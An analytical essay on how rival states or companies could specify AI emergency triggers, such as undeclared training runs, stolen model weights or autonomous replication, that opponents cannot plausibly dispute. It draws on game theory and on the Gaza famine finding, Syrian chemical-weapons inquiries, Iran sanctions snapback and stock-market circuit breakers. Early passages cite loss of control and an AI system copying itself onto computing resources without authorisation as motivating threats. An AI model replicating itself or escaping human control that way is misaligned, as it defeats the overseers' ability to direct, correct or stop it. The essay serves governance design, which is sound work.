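# Specifying AI emergency triggers that rival factions cannot plausibly dispute

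## What an emergency trigger is and why divided groups need one

An emergency trigger is an event that several parties define in advance, along with the response they commit to if it happens. Stock exchanges, for example, stop trading when a share index falls by a set percentage within a day, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is a panic. In artificial intelligence (AI), the parties would be rival states, competing companies or opposed political camps. They may all fear the same event but not believe one another about whether it has happened. With a trigger, they argue about what counts as an emergency before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt.

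Many proposed AI triggers are motivated by fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control is itself a poor trigger, because by the time everyone agrees that it has occurred, it may be too late to do much about it. Earlier and more concrete events are better candidates. One is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model; anyone with a copy can run the model. Another is the unexplained use of compute, the processing that goes into training or running AI models, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A third is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself on them without human authorisation.

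### The five parts

In an invented example, two governments suspect each other of secret AI projects and agree on a trigger. The *event* is a training run that its operator did not declare. The *threshold*, the measured value at which the trigger counts as met, is 10^27 operations. The *evidence* is electricity records, chip inventories and whatever inspectors find on site. The *certifier*, which settles whether the trigger has occurred, is a joint inspectorate with members from both countries. The *mandated response* is for the operator to halt the run and admit inspectors within three days.

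A pact that lacks one of these parts tends to break down where the part is missing. Without a threshold, the accused government will call the run too small to matter. If the two sides never agreed on what evidence counts, each will bring its own and reject the other's. Without a certifier, the decision falls to the government with the most to lose from confirming that the trigger was met. If no response is mandated, certifying an event leads only to a statement of concern.

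No person or body has to certify an automatic trigger, which fires when a published number crosses a threshold. A declared trigger fires only when a named authority judges that its conditions are met. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, either happen or don't, and have no natural number. The threshold then depends on how the event is defined, for example whether a partial copy counts as theft, or a copy that never left the building.

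### Red lines, tripwires and incident reports

A red line is a prohibition on an act or a capability, such as "No AI system may control the launch of nuclear weapons." Red lines are easy for governments to sign because they can do so without deciding what any of them will do if someone crosses one. A red line becomes a trigger once governments attach a response to it.

AI developers' own "tripwires" come closer. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes them as the "if" half of an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. His candidate tripwires include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research. By December 2024, Google DeepMind,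 OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

But a capability, unlike an event, has to be tested for, and in these frameworks the developer runs the process. Karnofsky also found that the companies' wording left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's threshold, for example, was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to a person with basic training who wanted to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as building the weapon. This would considerably reduce disputes over meaning, but it would not settle who runs the test or why a competitor should believe the result, and Karnofsky expressly sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability.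 A tripwire also binds only the company that adopts it, so rivals would be free to continue if OpenAI stopped at its own.

An ordinary incident report passes information from one party to another after something has gone wrong. The sender usually decides what to report, and the recipient is free to do nothing. Such a report can provide evidence for a trigger. Reports and triggers can also overlap, since a duty to notify a rival within hours of a defined event is itself a trigger with a very mild response.

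### Why groups that could resist together often do not

Parties that would all gain from a joint response may still fail to mount one. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studied this problem in domestic politics, where officials respect citizens' rights only if doing so is in their interest. He treated policing those rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve on their own. Fearon (2006) describes Weingast's game in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a working paper that extends it. A sovereign transgresses against one group, both groups or neither, and each group then chooses whether to acquiesce or challenge. A group gives something up by challenging, and only a joint challenge reverses the transgression. So a sovereign who wants to get away with it should attack one group at a time, and perhaps share the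 spoils with the other.

Suppose a reckless developer in a third country has released an AI system that is damaging the networks of one state. A rival state has suffered less so far. Only joint pressure will work, because the developer can buy chips and cloud services from either state. Each state loses 1 if it acts. If the pressure succeeds, the state under attack avoids a loss of 4 and its rival avoids a loss of 2. The table gives each state's net gain compared with neither acting, with the state under attack listed first.

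| | Bystander acts | Bystander holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State under attack acts** | 3, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **State under attack holds back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both states do best when both act, but if each expects the other to hold back, each does better by holding back too. Each state's choice depends on q, the chance that the other state joins. The state under attack expects to gain 4q − 1 from acting, so it acts when q exceeds 1/4. The bystander expects to gain 2q − 1, so it acts only when q exceeds 1/2.

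The chance q is the product of p, the chance that the other state accepts that the emergency is real, and r, the chance that it acts once it accepts this. Suppose each state has seen the damage for itself but puts p at 0.6, because it cannot tell what the other has seen or will admit to, and puts r at 0.8. Then q is 0.48, just below what the bystander needs, so the bystander stays out. The state under attack would have acted at 0.48, but it can work out that the bystander will stay out, so it does too. Neither state acts, although both know about the emergency and want a joint response.

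A public trigger changes the two states' beliefs without changing their payoffs. The states agree beforehand on what would count, a certifier announces that it has occurred, and each state knows that the other has heard. If p rises to nearly 1, q rises to about 0.8. The bystander then expects to gain 0.6 by acting and the state under attack expects to gain 2.2, so both act.

With r at 0.8, the state under attack needs p to exceed roughly 0.31, while the bystander needs more than 0.62. Evidence strong enough for the victim to act on may therefore be too weak for the bystander, so the party with less at stake sets the standard of proof for joint action. To block that action, an opponent needs only a denial plausible enough to bring p down to 0.6, even if nobody is convinced that the event never happened. A well-drafted trigger can settle whether the event occurred, but it cannot give a state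 a reason to keep its promise, so if r is 1/2 or lower, the bystander will not act even when p is 1.

### Where the shared cue comes from

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published in 1960) describes the same problem for a mob. Its members need to know when to act so that they all act at once. A leader could tell them, but the authorities can identify and remove a leader. An "incident" can replace the leader, because everyone sees it and can assume that the others will take it as the signal. Game theorists call such a cue a focal point. Among several possible outcomes, people settle on the one they expect others to expect. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, ranks the focal-point effect among the most important ideas in social theory and argues that political institutions depend on it.

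An emergency trigger is an incident that the parties have chosen in advance, whereas Schelling's incidents are unplanned. Fearon's models show why choosing in advance matters. In one of them, each citizen sees only what he receives from the ruler. If only the participants can see small protests, no peaceful equilibrium exists in which citizens get anything. Each citizen may know that the ruler has cheated him, but citizens cannot use that knowledge to act together.

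Elections solve this problem by pooling what citizens know privately, but their calendar matters just as much as the votes. Fearon (2011) argues that a fixed electoral calendar and known rules give citizens a public signal for rebellion if the ruler suspends the election or blatantly rigs it. Citizens who could not observe the ruler's original theft can all see that the vote did not take place. The threat of rebellion over a missed election thus makes the ruler hold the vote that pools their information. An AI pact could similarly use a missed inspection as its trigger. Whether a developer is hiding a dangerous training run is private knowledge, but the other parties can see whether it let inspectors in on the agreed date.

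Laboratory experiments give the coordination story some support. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) had a leader decide whether to take money from a victim and share it with a beneficiary. Successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when the victim and beneficiary could communicate freely instead of through a more restrictive channel. In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual decision-maker with a group and found the same rates of resistance in the repeated game, which matters here because states and companies are groups. The evidence is still indirect, because the first experiment tested the effect of conversation rather than of a line agreed in advance. Even with free conversation, joint resistance failed about two times in five.

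Not every trigger will serve as a focal point. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) considers how ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority by refusing to cooperate with offenders. It concludes that they need a shared scheme for deciding what is punishable and an institution that can spell the scheme out. The scheme will hold only if it has qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. Universality is the difficult one for AI. If only one country's companies could ever meet a trigger, that country will treat the trigger as a weapon, while the other country will favor it.

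Another difference is that Weingast's groups face a common opponent, while in AI the offender may be one of the parties, as when a signatory state protects its own developer. If there are only two parties, the coordination argument is then of little use, because the injured side has nobody left to coordinate with. The argument is useful again when there are several signatories, or when companies, officials and voters inside the offending state can also see the trigger and push for the response.

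### Three objections

The first objection is that the groups stand to lose different amounts, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the opponent offers the bystander 1 to stay out. The bystander then gives up 2 in total by acting, and success is worth only 2, so it would have to be certain of the other group's help just to break even. The usual reply is that the bystander's future protection is also at stake. In Weingast's efficient equilibrium, as Fearon explains it, each group helps the other because it expects to lose its own protection if it does not. If that protection is worth another 2 to the bystander, success is worth 4, and the bystander acts once q exceeds 1/2, even with the bribe on offer.

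Future benefits count for more when citizens are patient. Fearon's condition is that each citizen's benefit per period must be at least c(1 − δ)/δ, where c is what a citizen loses by rebelling and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a citizen puts on the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of about a ninth of that loss is enough. At δ = 0.5, the benefit must equal the whole loss. Governments that believe the AI race will be over in a few years in effect have a low δ, so the reply is weak for them. The other solution is to reduce the loss from acting. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) lists lower stakes, focal points and room for adaptation among the things a constitution needs in order to last. In the original game, halving the loss from acting halves both thresholds, to 1/8 and 1/4.

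An opponent can also stop just short of the line. Fearon's public signal works when a ruler cancels an election or rigs it blatantly, so a careful ruler will rig it only a little. The parties can partly solve this by drawing the line where the conduct just below it is tolerable, since stopping short is still a form of restraint. Outside observers help with violations that are harder to see. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election monitoring, reports that protests after elections are more likely and last longer when the monitors' verdict is negative. Credible monitors also discredit the "sore loser" who claims fraud after a fair defeat, and an AI certifier would need to do that too. The protest pattern is consistent with monitors' verdicts helping people to mobilize but doesn't prove it, since monitors presumably give their worst verdicts to the worst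 elections, which people might have protested anyway.

The last objection is that a line which fails once loses its force. This is true in Fearon's first model. The "social consensus" exists only as long as citizens have protested every past violation, and after a single lapse nobody protests again and the ruler keeps everything. The threat of this collapse also makes the arrangement work, because citizens accept the burden of protesting for fear of losing their collective reputation. But the collapse is permanent only because of the strategies Fearon chose to analyse. The game has other equilibria, and the payoffs don't prevent the groups from agreeing on a new line.

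They would start from a worse position, though. If one failure to respond lowers each state's estimate of r from 0.8 to 0.5, the bystander in the worked example will stay out next time, however clear the evidence is. A disputed event may do nearly as much damage as an ignored one, since the states that acted will remember which did not. The parties therefore have reason to adopt few triggers and to leave out any whose mandated response they already doubt they would carry out.

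## What makes a trigger hard to dispute

Once a trigger has fired, somebody usually stands to lose from the response and will look for a reason to refuse it. In the example of the undeclared training run, suppose the joint inspectorate reports a run of 2 × 10^27 operations in one of the two countries. The accused government can reply in four ways:

- *It did not happen.* The electricity went to something else, and the inspectors misread the records.
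- *It happened but does not meet the definition.* The chips were serving customers of an existing model, and the pact covers only training.
- *Someone else caused it.* A foreign company had rented the machines, or hackers had taken them over.
- *Whoever invoked the trigger had no right to.* The other government stopped admitting inspectors last year, so it can no longer call on the pact.

A government can try these denials one after another or all at once, even when they contradict each other. Each only has to be a plausible dispute, meaning a denial, true or false, that an informed and neutral observer could not dismiss on the available evidence.

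### What the parties see and what they can prove

Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) relies on a distinction between facts the parties can observe and facts a court can verify. In its model, a buyer and a seller both learn before delivery what the good is worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller, but neither can prove these figures to a court. A clause that cuts the price if the good turns out to be worth less is therefore useless, because a judge could not tell whether the condition had been met. The contract can depend only on what the court can check, such as whether the goods changed hands and how much the buyer paid, and the parties must bargain over everything else afterwards.

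Rival states can often observe an event without being able to prove it to others. Each may have watched through its own intelligence services as an AI system copied itself across foreign servers. If one then denies it, the other may be unable to disprove the denial without exposing its sources. A third state that is supposed to join the response hears two governments contradicting each other. To verify the event, it would need proof that does not depend on trusting whoever presents it.

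Other economists, including Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, have argued that a system of fines can make two parties who both know the truth reveal it. One party reports what happened, the other may challenge the report, and the fines make lying unprofitable. But rival states have no court to collect the fines, so they usually do better to pick a substitute event that outsiders can check, such as a missed inspection in place of a hidden training run. The substitute will sometimes occur when there is no danger and sometimes fail to occur when there is.

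### Rules and standards

A trigger's wording can be a precise rule or an open standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. If the law forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour, a court only has to find out how fast the driver went. If it forbids "excessive speed", the court must also decide what speed was excessive.

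Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Kaplow concluded that rules make sense for conduct that recurs often, since they are drafted once and used many times. Standards suit rare and varied events. AI emergencies are likely to be both, which seems to favour a standard such as "a serious loss of human control".

However, Kaplow's comparison assumes a court whose judgment even the losing side accepts. Between rivals, a standard also risks the loser rejecting the judge, and that risk can easily outweigh the effort of drafting a careful rule. But drafters of rules have to guess the future. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10^27 operations will miss it. Many real systems therefore combine fixed numbers with judgment, and disputes tend to arise over the parts that require judgment.

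### Whether it happened and whether it counts: famine in Gaza

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a system that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to grade hunger, with famine as the highest grade. A famine finding obliges nobody to act, so it lacks a mandated response, but it has the other four parts of a trigger. The IPC (2025) defines famine by three thresholds:

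- at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day, counted as excess mortality.

The malnutrition threshold depends on how health workers measure malnutrition. It is 30 per cent when they compare children's weight with their height, but 15 per cent when they measure upper-arm circumference, as FEWS NET, an American-funded famine early-warning network, explained in *Famine is now occurring in northern Gaza* (2025). Analysts can also find "famine with reasonable evidence" if they have direct evidence that two of the three thresholds have been crossed and judge from the wider evidence that the third probably has been too.

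On 22 August 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee, an expert panel that checks famine findings, published its *Conclusions and Recommendations* on Gaza. It concluded that famine with reasonable evidence was under way in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. In a telephone survey there in July, 36 per cent of respondents reported very severe hunger. Arm measurements of more than 15,000 children gave malnutrition rates of 12.7 to 19.9 per cent, according to FEWS NET. No mortality survey covered the crucial weeks, so the committee inferred that the third threshold, for deaths, had been crossed.

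Israel's foreign ministry answered the same day that "there is no famine in Gaza", as L'Orient Today reported in *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025). It also accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent "for this report only", according to JURIST, a legal news service, in *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025). Five days later, Israel asked the IPC to retract the finding, according to Reuters (2025).

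The record contradicts the accusation about the threshold. In a reply that The Jewish Chronicle published, the IPC pointed out that its manual already allowed the arm measurement and that analysts had used it for famine findings in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) adds that the IPC committee had applied the 15 per cent threshold in Gaza since March 2024. Four of its five reviews there had not led to the highest malnutrition grade. Because the rule was public beforehand, an outsider can check all this without trusting the IPC.

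The ministry's later objections were harder to dismiss. In *Systematic distortions in the IPC's Gaza report of August 25* (2025), the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs disputed that 15 per cent by arm measurement is equivalent to 30 per cent by weight and height. The committee had relied on nine surveys from the Middle East, in which the median rate by weight and height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm. The ministry said the same data gave a ratio of about 1.3. Dividing 30 by 1.9 gives an arm threshold of nearly 16 per cent, while dividing by 1.3 gives about 23 per cent. Some of the rates in Gaza Governorate were above 16 per cent and none reached 23, so whether the children's measurements met the threshold depends on which ratio is used. The committee defends its figure but acknowledges that other ways of averaging the surveys give somewhat different ratios.

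The 15 per cent threshold does not settle the grade by itself either. Above it, the committee still has to weigh food supplies, disease, sanitation and health care before choosing between the two highest grades. This makes sense for doctors and aid workers, who should not ignore a collapsed water system. But it makes a seemingly precise rule depend on an open-ended standard, which a hostile government will dispute.

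The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the finding. The threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day would be about 420 deaths a day among the Gaza Strip's 2.1 million people. In mid-August the Gaza health ministry attributed about six deaths a day to malnutrition. The IPC Famine Review Committee argued that this was only a fraction of the toll, because the count missed people who died at home and wounded people who died because malnutrition kept them from recovering. FEWS NET added that in past famines deaths had passed their threshold 4 to 12 weeks after malnutrition did. Both arguments are reasonable, but a sceptic can accept all the measurements and still reject the inference about deaths.

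A random survey of households would have answered many of these objections. Aid organisations planned one during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out. In Thomas's BBC interview, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*, Alex de Waal said Israel would not permit humanitarian data collection and then complained about the results. The committee also declined to classify North Gaza because it lacked evidence, though it judged conditions there similar or worse. So a demanding standard of proof can leave the worst-hit place without a finding, which benefits any party that controls access to it.

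Even the date of the data was disputed. The Times of Israel, in *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor*, quoted a critic, Zlochin, who said the correct data never crossed 15 per cent in Gaza City. The IPC Famine Review Committee replied that it works from a snapshot of a database that changes almost daily, and that the differences were too small to alter any finding. A pact between rivals should specify the day the dataset closes and what happens if later records change the answer.

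### How much a second alarm is worth

FEWS NET, the IPC's analysts and the review committee all agreed that famine had begun. Their judgments were not fully independent, because FEWS NET reached its classification jointly with the IPC, and all three relied on much the same telephone survey and arm measurements. Their agreement is therefore a much stronger check on the reasoning than on the data.

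The value of real independence is easy to calculate. Suppose an emergency has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any month. A detector catches 99 per cent of true emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet months. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is true is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

About ten in eleven alarms from this seemingly excellent detector are false, because quiet months are far more common than emergencies. A government that denies there is an emergency after a single alarm is therefore probably right.

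Now suppose the parties wait for a second, independent detector of the same quality to agree. Both detectors sound the alarm in 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, of true emergencies, but in only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of quiet months. When both sound the alarm, the chance that the emergency is real rises to about 91 per cent. The table gives the expected number of alarms in a million months with 1,000 true emergencies.

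| Alarm comes from | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two detectors, with a tenth of false alarms from a shared cause | 980 | 1,089 | 47% |
| Two detectors that always err together | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

Two detectors are independent if, in a quiet month, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If they aren't independent, multiplying their error rates is not valid. Even if a cause that fools both detectors accounts for only a tenth of each one's false alarms, a joint alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true. Two firms that monitor an AI developer by reading the same company logs may be close to the bottom row. Electricity records and a physical count of chips are a better pair because a faulty meter doesn't affect the count,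 though they would still fail together if someone faked both.

Two honest governments can also disagree because they start from different expectations. Suppose one puts the chance of the emergency at 0.1 per cent each month and the other at 0.01 per cent. If two detectors go off together, the first government will put the chance that the alarm is true at 91 per cent and the second at about 50 per cent. If a third independent detector also went off, both estimates would rise above 98 per cent. The governments could agree beforehand on how many detectors must go off, which would be easier than agreeing on how likely the emergency is.

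### Who caused it: chemical weapons in Syria

More detectors help show that an event happened, but they may not help identify who caused it. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city because the Syrian government had requested an investigation in March, after accusing rebels of an earlier attack. The mission's purpose was to establish the facts about alleged chemical weapons use, according to its final report, circulated as *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). The mission investigated 7 of the 16 reported incidents and concluded that someone had used chemical weapons in 5 of them.

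UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called the results for Ghouta "overwhelming and indisputable" (Global Issues, *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability*, 2013). The government and the rebels blamed each other for the attack. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, said the mission's task had been to find out "whether, not who" (United Nations, *Press Conference on Mission to Investigate Alleged Chemical Weapons Use in Syria*, 2013).

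The inspectors' rules for handling evidence made it harder for the Syrian government to claim that they had tampered with it. The inspectors had to split their samples with the state concerned. This was simple with blood but difficult with soil or metal, so Syrian officials travelled with those samples to the laboratory in Europe. At a press conference, a reporter asked why the rebels, whom the government was also accusing, had not been invited to send someone. The question was fair because a chain of custody that satisfies one suspect may not satisfy the other.

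In August 2015 the Security Council, with the support of both Russia and the United States, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed an extension in October 2017, and the investigators then blamed its Syrian ally for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions on 16 and 17 November, and the body had to stop work (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*).

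By then nobody on the Council was defending chemical weapons, and members were arguing instead about how the investigation had been conducted. In its draft resolution, Russia complained that investigators had not visited the sites and lacked a full chain of custody, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The American and British ambassadors answered that Russia would accept no inquiry that blamed its ally. Both complaints may have been justified. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, so Russia's objection had some substance, but Russia had good reason to press it whatever its merits.

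An emergency response cannot depend on a finding that takes nine years and a change of government, as one about a chemical attack in Syria did. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, approved a new attribution effort in June 2018, and a team began work the following year. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, on an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The report blamed the forces of the former president, Bashar al-Assad, according to Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. It was the first of these investigations that Syria cooperated with, and Syria did so only after Assad's fall. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that inspectors have since found undeclared weapons, including rockets similar to those fired at Ghouta.

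The parties can avoid some of these disputes by choosing a response that does not require identifying a culprit. At the 2013 press conference, Kane credited the investigation with compelling Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, a step that did not require agreement on who had fired the rockets. The threat of American air strikes probably mattered at least as much. A pact on stolen model weights could require every developer to tighten its security as soon as a theft is confirmed, though sanctions would still require identifying the thief.

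### Who may invoke it: sanctions on Iran

A party can also accept the facts but dispute the accuser's right to invoke the trigger. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, allowed any "participant State" to notify the Council of significant non-performance. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not use their own vetoes to stop sanctions from returning. They could block their return only by denying that a valid notification had been made.

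The United States left the deal in May 2018 and then tried to invoke this provision in August 2020. American officials argued that the resolution named their country as a participant and that nobody had amended it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, arguing that a state that had quit the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force. Iran had by then openly exceeded limits in the deal, so the dispute was mainly about whether the United States had standing to invoke the provision.

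France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a much stronger claim when they invoked the same provision on 28 August 2025, because they had never left the deal. The Council failed to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and the three countries treated them as restored in late September. Iran, Russia and China still denied that the notification was valid. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes.

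Two more sentences in the resolution could have settled whether a state keeps its right to invoke after leaving and whether a state accused of breaches loses that right. Precise wording takes little effort and works against denials of this kind, as it did against the claim that the IPC had invented a new threshold. But it could not have supplied the missing death counts in Gaza or got investigators to Khan Shaykhun, and a government that expects to lose an argument over wording can still dispute whatever the evidence leaves unsettled.

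## Stock exchange circuit breakers as automatic triggers

The best-tested automatic trigger is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading on all US stock exchanges. It compares the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies, with its level at the previous day's close. The table follows the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) and adds example index values for a previous close of 5,000.

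| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Suppose the index closes at 5,000 on Monday and falls to 4,650, the Level 1 threshold, at 10:00 a.m. on Tuesday. Trading in shares and share options stops until at least 10:15, when the exchanges begin holding auctions to find new prices. Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only once a day, so if the index recovers to 4,700 and then falls to 4,650 again, trading continues. A fall to 4,350, the Level 2 threshold, brings a second pause, and a fall to 4,000 closes the market until Wednesday. If the index first reached 4,650 at 3:30 p.m., there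 would be no pause, because regulators want an orderly close at 4:00. On Wednesday all three thresholds are recalculated from Tuesday's close, so a close of 4,600 would put Level 1 at 4,278.

### From the 1987 crash to March 2020

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that the disorder had itself interrupted trading, so the choice was between planned stops and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The quotation appears in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms.

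The first rule, from October 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. At the time, those were falls of 12 and 19 per cent. But share prices kept rising, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 per cent. In early 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the increase proved too small.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, or about 7 per cent, which closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later pointed out that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold, in percentage terms, on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The industry agreed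 that the thresholds were too low, and in 1998 the exchanges replaced them with falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

These thresholds turned out to be too high. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes, without a halt. According to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), a blog post by IEX, another US exchange, the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the plunge began at 2:32 and Level 1 no longer applied after 2:30. In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds, the later cut-off time and the change from the Dow to the S&P 500.

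The new rule first fired in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Level 1 halted trading on four days:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The SEC reviewed these four halts when it made the rule permanent, in an order headed *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Each time, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. About 5,000 options trades were still executed after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them.

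### Why hardly anyone disputes that it fired

The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, when most companies in the index had not yet completed the opening auction on their main exchange. Reviewers later did not question that the index had crossed 7 per cent, although a trader who wanted to reject the halt could have argued that the index was not yet reliable. They debated whether it made sense to halt trading so early.

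A circuit breaker's trigger is hard to dispute partly because it depends on a single public number that buyers and sellers all see at the same time. The number is calculated by a public method from the prices at which they trade, so a trader who doubts it can recalculate it.

The parties also know in advance who calculates the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, runs the calculation separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results. The MWCB Working Group still called the index a single point of failure because all three centres belong to one company, and the company said it intended to have a separate organisation run a second calculation. The group preferred an index to any single traded product because the price of one product is easier to distort. In December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500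 from about $365 to more than $378 and back in less than a second.

The exchanges that must respond already control trading, so they can halt it without traders' cooperation. In the two-state example at the start, a bystander could accept that there was an emergency and still stay out. A stockbroker can't opt out of a halt, because trading on the exchanges has stopped.

A Level 1 halt is also short, and it ends without anyone having to decide that the danger has passed. A trader who thinks the halt is unjustified loses only 15 minutes of trading, and the market would reopen before anyone could hear an appeal. A Level 3 halt lasts for the rest of the trading day, but none has ever occurred, so nobody knows whether traders would accept one as calmly.

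Regular rehearsals help settle disagreements before they matter. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the day after a Level 3 halt. They had agreed on a common procedure by March 2020.

### Whether the rule is wise

People disagree about whether circuit breakers do any good, and China's experience is the most striking evidence against them. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. It fired on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). On both days, trading resumed after the pause and the market soon fell to the 7 per cent limit. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to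 stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell as prices near a threshold and so pull prices towards it. Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 4,700 and Level 1 is 4,650. A fund that planned to sell in the afternoon now risks being delayed by a halt, so it sells at once. Its sale pushes the index to 4,690, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next fund a stronger reason to hurry. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that bringing orders forward in this way can make prices more volatile.

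*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a breaker to one without. In the model, investors dislike holding shares during a halt because they cannot respond to news. The price therefore has to fall further before anyone will buy, and volatility rises sharply near the threshold. The paper also examines trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely track the index. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely, broadly as the model predicts.

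These data are limited because the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent or more on only five days between the introduction of the current rule and the MWCB Working Group's report in March 2021, all of them in March 2020. Evidence about trading behaviour near the 7 per cent threshold therefore comes largely from a single fortnight, when trading would have been frantic anyway.

Studies of that fortnight disagree. The working group looked at where prices stopped falling. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and recovered without reaching Level 1, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 per cent without reaching Level 2. The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent, and it drew no conclusion about 20 per cent. This is a weak test because the magnet effect concerns how fast people sell as the index nears a threshold, which a day's lowest price does not show.

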